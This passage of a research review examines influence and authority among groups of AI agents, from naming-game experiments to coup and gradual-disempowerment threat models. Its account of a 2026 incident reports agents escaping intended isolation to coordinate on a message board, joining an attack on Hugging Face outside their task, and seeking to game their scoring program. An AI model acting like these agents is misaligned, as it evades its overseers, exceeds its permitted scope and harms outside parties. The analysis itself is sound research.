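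Whether a group benefits from giving one agent most of the weight depends on which agent it is. For example, suppose five agents face a question with ten options. Four share a misconception, and each gives 50% to the same wrong answer and 5% to the right one. The fifth gives 90% to the right answer. Averaging their beliefs puts the wrong answer ahead, by 40% to 22%, while deferring to the most confident agent gives the right answer. If only the confident agent had held the misconception, deferring to it would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

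In practice, the benefit of discussion was small. When agents on GPT-5.4 Mini discussed the MMLU-Pro questions without special prompts, they got 82.6% right. Averaging their starting beliefs would have scored 80.4%, and the best set of fixed weights 82.0%. On the common-sense questions, discussion did no better than averaging. More confident agents had more influence in these groups, but confidence only roughly indicated who was right.

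### Is influence a stable trait?

The agents in those groups ran on the same model, so much of an agent's weight came from how sure it happened to be about a particular question. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) asked in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* whether some agents are persistently more influential than others, including when they run on different models.

Simulated networks of 48 agents judged 20 statements about medicines, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma". In each of ten rounds, an agent read its neighbors' roles and how many of them agreed, disagreed or were unsure, and then gave its own judgment. In some groups every agent ran on one general-purpose Llama model. Other groups included 14 other versions of the model, trained on material from fields such as medicine, chemistry and mathematics. All the models were the same size.

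After an agent changed its belief, the researchers gave it a positive influence score if its neighbors then moved in the same direction more than randomly chosen agents did. They then divided the variation in these scores into parts due to the agent, the network and the statement.

An agent's identity explained little of the variation in how influential agents were in a given discussion. It explained very little when all agents ran on the general-purpose model, 5.75% with specialist models and random roles, and 2.95% when roles matched each model's specialty.

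Even a small stable share can become noticeable over many discussions. If the remaining variation is independent from one discussion to the next, averaging over many discussions reduces it and leaves the stable part. With a stable share of 5.75%, about 55% of the differences between agents' average scores over 20 discussions would be stable, and with 2.95%, about 38% would be. Someone who followed the group for months might therefore be able to tell which agents were generally influential, even though this would be hard to tell from a single discussion.

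The study uses "influence" in a narrower sense than Bause and colleagues do, because an agent gets a score only by changing its own belief. An agent that kept its view for ten rounds while all the others adopted it would score nothing, although the Friedkin–Johnsen model would give it most of the weight. The agents also couldn't argue with each other, since they saw only counts and roles. Savcisens and colleagues describe the differences between agents as a tendency toward opinion leaders, but say this doesn't establish a fixed hierarchy of leaders and followers. They tested only small models from one family, on one kind of question.

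### Which model's convention wins

Questions about exams or medicines have right answers, so an agent may carry more weight because it has better evidence. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *Who Is the Influencer?* by using a naming game, in which agents choose among meaningless words.

In their version, 24 agents choose among three labels, which are random five-letter strings such as "fmhja". Each agent remembers the last 20 labels it heard. The program repeatedly picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker looks at its memory and says one label, and the listener adds it to its memory and drops the oldest one. The prompt doesn't ask the agents to agree, but nearly every group ends up using a single label.

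To see which model's label would win, the researchers mixed eight agents from each of three models in the same family and filled every agent's memory with its own model's label. They tested seven families from four developers and ran 108 trials for each family. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest's. When they mixed only two models, the stronger model's label won between 67% and 83% of trials in the four families tested this way, against 50% expected by chance.

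Most of these trials measure the pull of a group of identical agents, so they provide little evidence about the pull of a single agent. But the researchers also ran the Gemma 4 family in groups of three, with one agent per model. The largest model's label won 69% of those 36 trials. It won 50% when memory had room for only six labels, and 72% when it had room for 40. A single agent can therefore have this advantage too, and the size of the advantage depends on memory size, which the group's designer controls.

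The advantage disappeared among models of similar size. When three models of about 30 billion parameters from different families played one another, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a substantial lead in size or capability to dominate. But the three models were not equally capable. Their developers report MMLU-Pro scores of 85% for Gemma 4 31B and 69% for Qwen 2.5 32B, a gap about as large as the one between the largest and smallest Gemma models. So a higher benchmark score brought a clear advantage only among models of the same family.

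To explain the pattern, the researchers estimated how strongly each model favors the label that is most common in its memory. If $m_k$ is the share of the memory that label $k$ takes up, the model says that label with probability

$$x_k = m_k\left[1 + w\left(m_k - \sum_l m_l^2\right)\right]$$

They call $w$ the model's assertion strength. At $w = 0$, an agent whose memory is 60% one label says it 60% of the time. At $w = 2.52$ it says it 72% of the time, and at $w = 3.44$, 77%. The researchers found $w$ by going back through the log of each game and comparing what every speaker said with what was in its memory:

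| Family | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

Within each family, the model with the higher strength also won more often. A strong model keeps repeating its own label as other labels gradually enter its memory, but a weak model starts repeating the labels it receives. Over many exchanges, the strong model's label becomes more common.

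Minegishi and colleagues point out that this agreement is a check on consistency, not a prediction, because they estimated the strengths from the same games whose winners they wanted to explain. For the commercial models, the same method could not distinguish the large and medium versions, but the large version's label still won more often, so something other than $w$ may have affected the outcomes.

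The researchers conjecture that larger models win because they are better at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. An agent's memory is part of its prompt, and earlier research found that larger models follow such examples more faithfully. The conjecture is plausible, but the experiment did not measure in-context learning separately. Larger models could also differ in how they handle, for instance, shuffled lists or formatting instructions.

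A better test would measure each model's strength before the game and use it to predict the winner. An informative match would be the medium Qwen 3.5 model against the smallest Gemma 4 model. The Qwen model scores much higher on MMLU-Pro (85% against 69%) but has a lower fitted strength (1.55 against 2.52). If the Gemma model's label usually won, a habit of repeating the majority would seem a better explanation than capability.

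### Stubborn minorities and the shape of the network

Once a group has settled on a convention, a single agent that prefers another one usually cannot change it. A committed minority, whose members never change their choice, can do so if it is large enough. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which the necessary share was about 25% in groups of people. In the language-model groups that Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied in 2025, the share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model.

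Ashery and colleagues let every agent meet every other. Passaro and colleagues asked what changes when each agent can meet only certain others. They simulated populations of up to 100,000 agents playing a naming game with two words, such as "she" and "he". Running a live model for every exchange would have cost too much, so they used tables of how four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, respond to each possible memory.

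In one set of simulations, 10,000 agents began in agreement on one word while a committed minority kept using the other. The researchers looked for the smallest minority that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs, and placed it in different parts of the network. The median results across models and words were:

| Network | Committed agents have the most contacts | Committed agents placed at random | Committed agents have the fewest contacts |
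|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal numbers of contacts | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Nearly equal numbers of contacts | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

The committed agents behaved the same way in every position, so the differences within each row come from position alone. In these simulations, well-connected agents have more influence mainly because they take part in more exchanges.

Even in the best positions, 2.6% of the population is 260 agents. For several word pairs in the Llama populations, however, between 1 and 32 committed agents overturned a convention, although these numbers are smaller than the search could reliably measure. The Llama populations also abandoned some conventions when there were no committed agents, so an observer might credit a single committed agent with a change that would have happened without it.

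The structure of a network can affect a group's decision more than any agent in it. When every simulated GPT-4o agent could meet every other, populations of 5,000 or more always settled on "she" over "he". When each agent had only four fixed contacts, they settled on "he" 95% of the time in populations of 10,000 and every time in populations of 100,000. This kind of reversal occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when everyone could meet, but they always agreed when each had four fixed contacts. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept reshuffling the contacts, so it depended on agents meeting the same neighbors repeatedly.

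Agents in networks with few contacts usually took longer to agree, sometimes up to 12 times as long. For most of the models, conventions were also easier to overturn in these networks, but Llama's preferred words were harder to replace. Passaro and colleagues therefore caution against generalizing from four models. Their game is also much simpler than a real discussion, since the agents never give reasons.

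### Power or only a tendency?

The agents in these experiments clearly have weight, in that their presence affects what the group decides. Whether they also have power depends on whether they can choose how to use that weight and steer the decision toward different ends.

In the naming game, the case for power rests on Abizadeh's test of whether an outcome would occur if the agent came to favor it. Minegishi and colleagues rotated the labels among the models, and the strongest model's label tended to win whichever string it was. The group would therefore probably have adopted a different label if that model had started with it.

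The researchers, however, chose the model's label by filling its memory, and they could have made the group adopt almost any string this way. The model did not try to make its label win. It repeats whatever label is most common in its memory, even if a weaker model introduced it. In the 7 to 9% of trials that the smallest models won, the larger models seem to have helped spread the winning label once it had taken hold. An agent that promotes a rival's label as readily as its own has a strong effect on the group but isn't exercising power over it. In this case, whoever decides what goes into the agent's memory has that power.

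Committed agents follow a fixed rule, like the scheduling program, so the person who set that rule and placed them in the network holds the power. Stubbornness in a discussion is harder to judge. One agent might keep its answer because it has checked the proof and found no mistake, and might change its mind at once if someone showed it a mistake. Another might repeat its answer whatever anyone said. The Friedkin–Johnsen model could give both the same stubbornness and the same weight, but a researcher could tell them apart by having another agent present a sound objection.

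One could object that this asks too much of agents, because people also owe much of their influence to traits they never chose. A committee chair with a deep voice and a confident manner may sway every meeting without planning to. We would still say she has power, but that is because she could use the same manner to argue for a different budget next week.

The equivalent experiment for an AI agent would give it a different aim in each discussion. Suppose a question has four defensible answers, and groups choose each of them 25% of the time. The researcher randomly assigns one agent an answer to argue for and lets it decide how. If groups choose the assigned answer 60% of the time, whichever it is, the agent can use its influence for whichever answer it is given. If groups follow the agent only when it argues for the answer it would have given anyway, its influence comes from its conviction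 on that question, and it can't easily use that influence for anything else. In Smith and colleagues' experiments with pairs of agents, some models could often draw a peer toward an approach the researchers had chosen, which suggests that they would do well on such a test.

The operator would still have set the aim, and to have power in the full sense, the agent would also need a lasting advantage. The advantages most likely to last come from the model, which its developer can change and all its instances share. An agent on a strong model may regularly prevail over agents on weaker ones, but it has no such advantage over agents on the same model. When Minegishi and colleagues filled a population with a single model and started every agent with an empty memory, the winning label varied with the random seed.

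## Authority to direct other agents' work

An agent can also gain a lasting advantage over others running on the same model if it holds a position with directive authority, which is the ability to give other agents tasks or orders that they carry out. For example, a planner in a coding team has this authority if the coder treats the planner's output as its next task.

Directing an agent is different from persuading it. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) distinguishes directive power, which sets a commitment, from interpretative power, which produces beliefs. An agent that convinces a tester that a patch is dangerous leaves the tester to decide what to do about it. If a coordinator assigns the tester to test the patch, the tester may do so without having any view about it.

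### Assigned, elected and emergent authority

An agent can get authority to direct other agents' work from designers who make it the manager, or from a group that elects it. It can also gain authority informally, if other agents start doing the jobs it hands out and come to expect more from it.

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot's 1996 work on institutionalized power explains what an agent gains by taking office. As Sileno, of the University of Amsterdam, describes it, they treat power as a "count-as" conditional, written $A \Rightarrow_s B$, under which act $A$, when performed by certain parties, counts as $B$ in institution $s$. In the coding team, the message "task 12 goes to the coder" counts as an assignment if the planner sends it, but only as a suggestion if the tester does. On Moltbook, an order from one ordinary account to another doesn't count as an assignment, because no rule gives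 it that effect.

This power differs from permission, although Sileno notes that computer systems generally don't distinguish the two. If the operator has told the planner to assign nothing after six o'clock and it assigns a task at seven, the assignment is still valid, even though the planner wasn't permitted to make it. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) models a system in which an act triggers the updates that the rules prescribe no matter who performs it, and power determines only whether the act was legitimate. In such a system, a coder could end up working on a task that nobody had the power to assign.

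Agents can also ignore a valid order. Artikis and Sergot make this point about open systems, where parties with competing interests build the agents and nobody can inspect an agent's internal state. Agents in these systems may break the rules by accident or on purpose. The rules determine which orders are valid, but someone still has to measure whether agents follow those orders.

### Five measures of directive authority

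Suppose a coordinator assigns jobs to B and C. B passes parts of its job to D and E, and D passes part of its own to F. The coordinator made two of the five assignments, or 40%. But all five other agents are doing work that began with the coordinator, and the longest chain of delegation has three steps.

An agent's share of assignments can therefore understate how far its orders reach. Counting every agent downstream can overstate it, because an agent may change a job before passing it on. If a job keeps its original purpose 70% of the time at each step, F's work serves the coordinator's purpose about 34% of the time.

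Neither number measures whether the agents did the work. The compliance rate does, but it needs to be compared with how often they would do the same work unasked or for a stranger.

Another measure of authority is how much followers give up to comply. Getting an agent to abandon its own task takes more authority than getting it to spend ten seconds on a reply, but this depends on how much the agent thinks it is giving up. An agent that thinks it has a 5% chance of finishing its task loses little by abandoning it.

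Finally, if the director leaves and everyone follows a replacement's orders the next day, the authority belonged mainly to the position. If the same work continues with no director, the orders may have made little difference.

### Managers in the Hierarchical Game

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested assigned and elected managers in the Hierarchical Game. In each of 20 rounds, five agents receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the five. An agent gets back 0.32 of every token it contributes, so keeping all 20 leaves it 13.6 tokens better off than contributing them all.

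One of the five agents is the manager. It sees what each agent contributed, while the others see only the total. It can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment, and each token costs the target 3. It has a similar budget for rewards. Spending 5 tokens on a free rider takes away 15, which is more than the 13.6 the agent gains by free riding. The manager can therefore make free riding unprofitable for two workers in the same round, but not for all four.

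The manager doesn't assign tasks, so the game mainly tests authority backed by rewards and punishments. Seyedin and colleagues report that a manager made Grok 3 fully cooperative, raising the share of cases in which its agents contributed something from 16% to 100%. But in this comparison, only the groups with a manager could exchange messages. When Grok agents could communicate but had no manager, they contributed in 95% of cases. Qwen Plus agents contributed in 0% of cases with neither a manager nor communication, 62% with communication alone, and between 56% and 76% with both. Most of the apparent effect of having a manager could therefore come from communication.

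A fairer comparison used groups of five different models that could communicate throughout. Removing the manager lowered the contribution rate by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the groups that included Qwen, and by 0.5 points in the group that didn't. This suggests that having a manager mattered mostly because of Qwen.

The researchers also put one model in charge of four agents from another family. Qwen workers contributed in 91 to 95% of cases under each of three managers, and the results list no punishments or rewards. The manager may have affected how much workers gave, since Claude workers averaged 10 tokens under a Qwen manager and 19.9 under a Grok manager. Without punishments or rewards, this difference would have to come from what the managers said or how much they contributed themselves.

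All of these figures are uncertain. Two of the experiments tested groups made up only of Gemini agents, with no manager and no communication. The conditions were apparently the same, but the agents contributed in 96% of cases in one experiment and 55.5% in the other. Most conditions had five trials, and those with a manager from another model family had two. The paper gives no variance estimates.

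### Elections and private deals

In the versions with elections, the agents chose a manager every five rounds. The current manager defended its record, and all the candidates gave speeches and could send private offers to individual voters. Groups that ran on a single model kept their manager in all 27 elections. Mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48 elections, and each time the job passed between Claude and Grok.

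If agents had voted at random, incumbents would have lost most of these elections. But an incumbent can win with only its own vote and one other if three rivals get one vote each, and Seyedin and colleagues found that the opposition did split its votes. The mixed groups also had little reason to want a new manager, because their members were already contributing in 99 to 100% of cases. Staying in office shows that a manager's position is secure, but not that workers would obey an order they disliked.

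Paying the manager 5 extra tokens a round made agents compete harder for the job. The table shows how many private deals each model offered per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round):

| Model | No salary | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

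These offers rarely gave candidates power over voters. Among deals the researchers could trace from vote to reward, both sides kept the deal only 18% of the time. The voter broke it in 39% of cases and the manager in 33%. Some "deals" may have been ordinary campaign promises, such as one in which a Claude agent promises to reward cooperative agents and asks for the recipient's vote. The researchers had not checked their categories against human judgments.

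### Bosses and kings

A manager may have power because it controls something that others need. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model drew money from a shared pool for up to 12 rounds. The pool started at \$120. Whatever remained after each round doubled, up to a limit of \$120, but the pool collapsed if less than \$12 remained. The group could therefore take \$60 every round without shrinking the pool.

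In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time, and each can take up to \$30. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the most unequal version, the king also announces how much is in the pool and can lie about it.

Borah compared how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Averaged over eleven models, this survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, even though the boss's only formal advantage was moving last. The rate was 72.7% lower than among equals with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king that announced the pool's size.

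Different models used the same powers very differently. With GPT-4o as king, the pool survived in all five runs. In the run that Borah shows in detail, the king took little until the last round, when the pool no longer needed to last. GPT-4o-mini kings took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool lasted only one round.

A king can ruin the other agents' prospects whatever they do, but this is not authority to direct them, because kings give no orders for them to obey or refuse. A coordinator that controlled its team's computing budget could both assign work and ruin its workers' prospects, and the workers might then obey for fear of losing the budget.

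### Authority in a simulated village

Authority may also emerge in a group that has no manager. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds. Six agents belonged to one family, six to another, and six had no family. In each round, agents made speeches and proposed how others should divide their labor among three resources. Each agent then decided for itself whether to follow the proposals.

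Ji and colleagues scored each agent's "decision authority" by how closely its proposals matched what the other agents then did. Agents that made more proposals scored much higher. The complexity of an agent's speeches, its accumulated wealth and its bonds with others had no robust effect. The researchers conclude that authority came from controlling the agenda.

However, the score doesn't compare the result with what would have happened without the proposal. Agents soon settled into stable specialties, so if A proposed that B keep growing its usual crop, A would get a high score for a decision B had already made. An agent that made no proposals to others automatically scored zero, so part of the link between proposals and authority comes from how the score is defined.

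Authority remained uneven over the 30 rounds, but different agents could have led each time. In one table, strong social bonds gave family members much more authority when all agents had the same skills, but another table shows almost no such effect for what appears to be the same model and conditions.

The agents' design affected the scores. Each agent normally had extra steps for judging others' behavior emotionally and morally and for updating its bonds with them. Removing these steps lowered average decision authority from 0.186 to 0.056 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.382 to 0.234 with a Gemini model. The agents' designers may therefore affect how readily agents follow one another, even without appointing a leader.

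### Coordinators on an unsanctioned message board

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. It intended to keep them isolated, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

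Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and shared the aim of getting a passing score anyway. An agent called PHASEONE10841 started the board by asking for help. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task but a much larger budget arrived and asked for its notes. PHASEONE10841 handed over its findings, and Wijk and colleagues describe the newcomer as its designated successor. The newcomer decided that too many agents were duplicating one another's work and began to coordinate them, although no designer or election had given it a role.

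This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, or about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. If 300 agents had shared the assigning equally, each would have sent about 0.3%. The agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received at least one assignment that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

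One line of research gives some evidence that the coordinator's assignments mattered. A few agents tried it on 9 July, but work on it then mostly stopped. The coordinator made it a priority, named new owners and told them to recruit volunteers. A dozen or more agents offered help, and the project produced a useful result on 11 July. The coordinator also appointed an owner for another project, but that project made little progress.

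Some of the work harmed the agents that did it. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. One agent promised to take part but then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its score was already lost and that the information would help hundreds of others. The first agent seems to have gone ahead reluctantly. An agent with a very large budget also agreed to end its run early, after concluding that its chances might already be close to zero. Agents that expected to fail anyway may have lost much less than it appears.

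### Rules that nobody had designed

The agents developed their own rules for working together. They marked a message HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, used VETO to block a plan, and used "owner" to identify the agent responsible for a piece of work. In Jones and Sergot's terms, posting VETO came to count as forbidding an action, although no designer had given the word that meaning.

Agents sometimes followed these rules carefully. One wanted to replace a shared file whose owner had stopped responding. It checked how others had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and gave others time to veto before it acted. The owner later returned and thanked it. Another agent asked the board whether it could email a stranger for access to some data. When a different agent vetoed the email as social engineering, the agent that had asked accepted the decision.

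The rules also failed. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead. Another discovered that someone had changed its work despite its HOLD, and it set out to undo the change.

Anyone could post under any name, so an order did not always come from its apparent sender. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures, and agents sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature. The practice outlasted the agents that introduced it, as a later wave of agents found the board and adopted signatures too.

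Few agents refused, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out, and another that kept taking part but declined some actions on ethical grounds. Many others recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyze the records, and they warn that these agents may have exaggerated how well coordinated the activity was.

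### Did the coordinator have power?

The coordinator meets most of the conditions for holding power over others. Its behavior makes sense as pursuing a goal, because it looked for gaps in the work and assigned agents to fill them. It also had discretion. For example, it sent some assignments during the Hugging Face attack but seemed to lose interest when they produced nothing relevant to its aims. OpenAI set the original task but did not choose a coordinator or approve the assignments, so the coordinator was not simply passing on its operator's orders.

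Its power was limited in scope and duration. Other agents, including one called JAN183411, did most of the coordinating in the attack. An AI classifier looked at the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It listed a direct assignment or division of labor for only 25, and the hope of learning about the program that would score their work for 97. All of this happened within a few days, too short a time to show that any agent had lasting authority.

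The main objection is that the agents would have done the same work without a coordinator. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and most had the same goal. Many were working on the coordinator's projects before it assigned anyone to them. They also took risks for agents with no special standing. In one early case, an agent agreed to another's request to try a dangerous experiment, and its run ended soon afterward. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they obeyed almost anyone.

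This objection explains why agents were willing to work better than it explains which agent did what. A hundred identical agents may all choose the same project for the same reasons and leave three other projects untouched. Assigning them to different projects would change the result even if none of them worked harder.

The coordinator's large budget gave it an advantage over most instances of the same model, because it had time to track the projects and follow up on them. Another instance with a large budget might have become the coordinator if this one had never arrived. If so, the group didn't depend on this particular instance, but whichever instance held the position could still have had power over the others.

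Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the coordinators whom the investigators had identified as central to the attack. The cause is unknown, though the investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Activity related to the attack then fell sharply. This does not show that the attack depended on the coordinators, because many ordinary agents had stopped too and the attack had not produced the results the agents wanted. The remaining agents returned to an earlier project and made progress on it by 13 July, so at least some cooperation continued without those coordinators.

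A researcher could test the objection that agents would have done the work anyway by using a harmless task and delivering only a random half of a coordinator's assignments. If agents completed 60 of 100 jobs when the assignments were delivered and 45 of 100 when they were withheld, the assignments would account for 15 of the 60 completed jobs.

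## When influence among agents becomes a concentration of power

The coordinator on the July message board led other agents for only a few days. Whether such a lead is a concern depends on what it could become. A few agents might come to dominate other agents, a few people might use agents to dominate everyone else, or AI systems might collectively displace human control without any single system standing out. A measure that detects one of these dangers can miss the others.

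### Who dominates whom

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the term "agentic inequality" for the danger when some agents are much stronger than others. People who can afford more powerful agents, or more of them, might use them to out-argue, out-bargain or exploit other people's agents. Suppose a tenant's agent negotiates the rent with a landlord's agent that can use a hundred times as much computing on each reply. If the tenant's agent loses the negotiation, the tenant pays more rent. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues thought that access to AI was not much more unequal than access to other internet services, but they warned that this could change if paying for more computing when using AI bought much better results.

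Someone who controls enough agents may not need to win arguments with other people's agents. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Leaders could avoid this by replacing staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could also build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. Forethought's summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, names heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely plotters. The agents in such a coup might have no more power of their own than the scheduling program did, because they would only carry out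 their controllers' plans.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people as a whole could lose the ability to influence what happens, even without a plot or a dominant agent. The paper argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labor, and governments depend on taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, companies and states will have less reason to serve people. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide. People could lose influence this way even if each replacement makes sense to whoever orders it and every agent does exactly what its operator asks.

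Making agents obey their operators helps against agents that seek power for themselves, but it could make a coup easier. Kulveit and colleagues argue that obedience would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two scenarios of this gradual kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This assumption could fail, because people who were losing their incomes might vote to restrict AI long before they lost the ability to do so. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that companies profiting from automation would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make restrictions harder to pass. Studies of agent communities can't show which of these pressures would win, because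 that depends on politics.

### What a measure of concentration needs

To say that power is concentrated, one has to specify what is divided, who holds the shares and over what period, and know whether others could displace the leaders.

The quantity could be upvotes, weight in a group's decisions, or the number of tasks that others carry out on request. Once each holder has a share, the Herfindahl index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, adds up the squares of the shares:

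$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl index, $H$, is 1 when a single holder has all the influence, and $1/n$ when $n$ holders have equal shares. Its inverse, $1/H$, is the number of equal holders that would give the same value of $H$. The index is useful on a site with millions of idle accounts because new accounts with no influence leave it unchanged, whereas they raise the Gini coefficient.

Suppose 100 agents each have 1% of the influence in a community. The index is $100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.01$, the lowest possible value for 100 agents. If one person operates 60 of them and the other 40 have separate operators, the index by operator is $0.6^2 + 40 \times 0.01^2 = 0.364$. If 80 of the agents also run on one company's model and 20 on another's, the index by developer is higher still:

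| Holder | Shares | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 100 shares of 1% | 0.01 | 100 |
| Operator | 60% and 40 shares of 1% | 0.364 | 2.7 |
| Model developer | 80% and 20% | 0.68 | 1.5 |

Which row to use depends on who can steer the agents. If the operator of the 60 agents can direct them all toward one goal, it makes sense to add up their shares. If she only rents them to 60 clients who each give their own instructions, it makes more sense to measure each client's share separately. The developer's 80% matters most if the company can change how its model behaves in every account at once.

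Even a correct index can understate power. If the 100 agents decide by majority vote, the operator who controls 60 of them wins every vote, although the index is only 0.364. If an operator controlled 40, the index would be only 0.166, but she would still win almost every vote if the other 60 agents voted independently and at random, because she would need only 11 of them for a majority.

The index also depends on the period it covers. Suppose one of ten agents gets all the attention each day, and each agent has one turn in ten days. The index is 1 for each day but 0.1 for the ten days together. Moltbook's leading accounts kept changing, so a one-day snapshot would exaggerate how much lasting influence any of them had.

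A manager that wins every election may be entrenched or may just be good at the job. Its share of influence would be the same in both cases, so no index of shares can show whether leaders are replaceable. To find out, a researcher would have to make the manager perform badly and see whether the group replaced it.

### Do groups of agents develop elites?

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, looked for concentration in groups of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. All agents in a group ran on the same model, usually GPT-4o-mini, and had the same tools. The researchers varied which agents could communicate and recorded about 98,000 runs.

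The researchers divided the agents' work into claims, such as a proposed solution or an objection to one. Other agents could revise a claim, contradict it, merge it with others or delegate part of the work. An original claim and all the claims that follow from it form a cascade. For example, if one agent proposes a solution, another revises it, a third objects and a fourth merges all three contributions, the cascade contains four claims.

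What follows a heavy-tailed distribution in this study is the size of the cascades. Most were small, but a few were enormous. Venkatesh and Cui describe the sizes with a truncated power law, in which the probability of a cascade with $x$ events is

$$P(x) \propto x^{-\alpha} e^{-x/x_c}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly cascades become rarer as their size increases, and $x_c$ is the approximate size beyond which they become rarer even faster. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, $\alpha$ was 2.22 and $x_c$ was 57, so a cascade of 100 events should be about 800 times rarer than one of 10.

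The researchers fitted several curves to the cascades above a minimum size and compared them using likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how probable the data would be under each curve. The truncated power law did better than both a power law without a cutoff and a log-normal curve, which also has a long tail.

However, some of the published numbers are inconsistent. With a cutoff of 57, even a sample this large would almost never contain a cascade of 500 events, but the largest had 1,320. The total number of cascades is about 411,000 in one table and about 170,000 in another. Cascade sizes may well vary enormously, but the evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the tests suggest.

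The "intellectual elites" of the title are the agents that produced the most claims. The top 10% of agents produced 17% of the claims in groups of 8 and 29% in groups of 512, compared with 10% if all had contributed equally. Upvotes in Moltbook's first days were much more concentrated. Here too, one reported figure can't be right, because the busiest agent in groups of 8 is listed as producing 4% of the claims, and the largest of eight shares must be at least 12.5%.

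An agent that writes many claims may still have little influence on the others. Venkatesh and Cui attribute the concentration to preferential attachment among claims. In their model, the chance that agents respond to a claim next is proportional to $x^\beta$, where $x$ is the number of responses it already has. For GPT-4o-mini, $\beta$ was about 0.16, so a claim with 100 responses was only about 1.4 times as likely to get the next one as a claim with 10, compared with ten times as likely if $\beta$ had been 1. This advantage also belongs to the claim rather than the agent that wrote it, so the agent gains a lasting lead only if its later claims do well too. The researchers did not test how the groups would have managed without their busiest agents.

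Groups performed best at moderate levels of activity. At the highest levels, 68% of runs failed, and the failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones. Venkatesh and Cui then added a rule that made agents merge competing versions whenever unresolved disagreement passed a threshold. Success rates rose by 2% to 12% relative to their previous level, with the largest gains on planning tasks in densely connected groups. The rule also reduced the busiest agents' share of the work.

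This is good evidence that the groups suffered from too little merging. It is much weaker evidence that elites did any harm, because the rule changed both things at once. A comparison of the GPT-4o-mini groups by communication pattern doesn't suggest that concentration hurt performance:

| Who could communicate | Share of work done by the top 10% | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent with its neighbors in a chain | 17% | 43% |
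| Agents in a hierarchy | 21% | 53% |
| Everyone through a central agent | 32% | 47% |
| Everyone with everyone | 32% | 48% |

The least concentrated groups were the least successful, and hierarchies, which were only slightly more concentrated, were the most successful. The pattern of communication probably affected both concentration and success, so the table doesn't show that concentration helped.

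### How influence among agents could reach people

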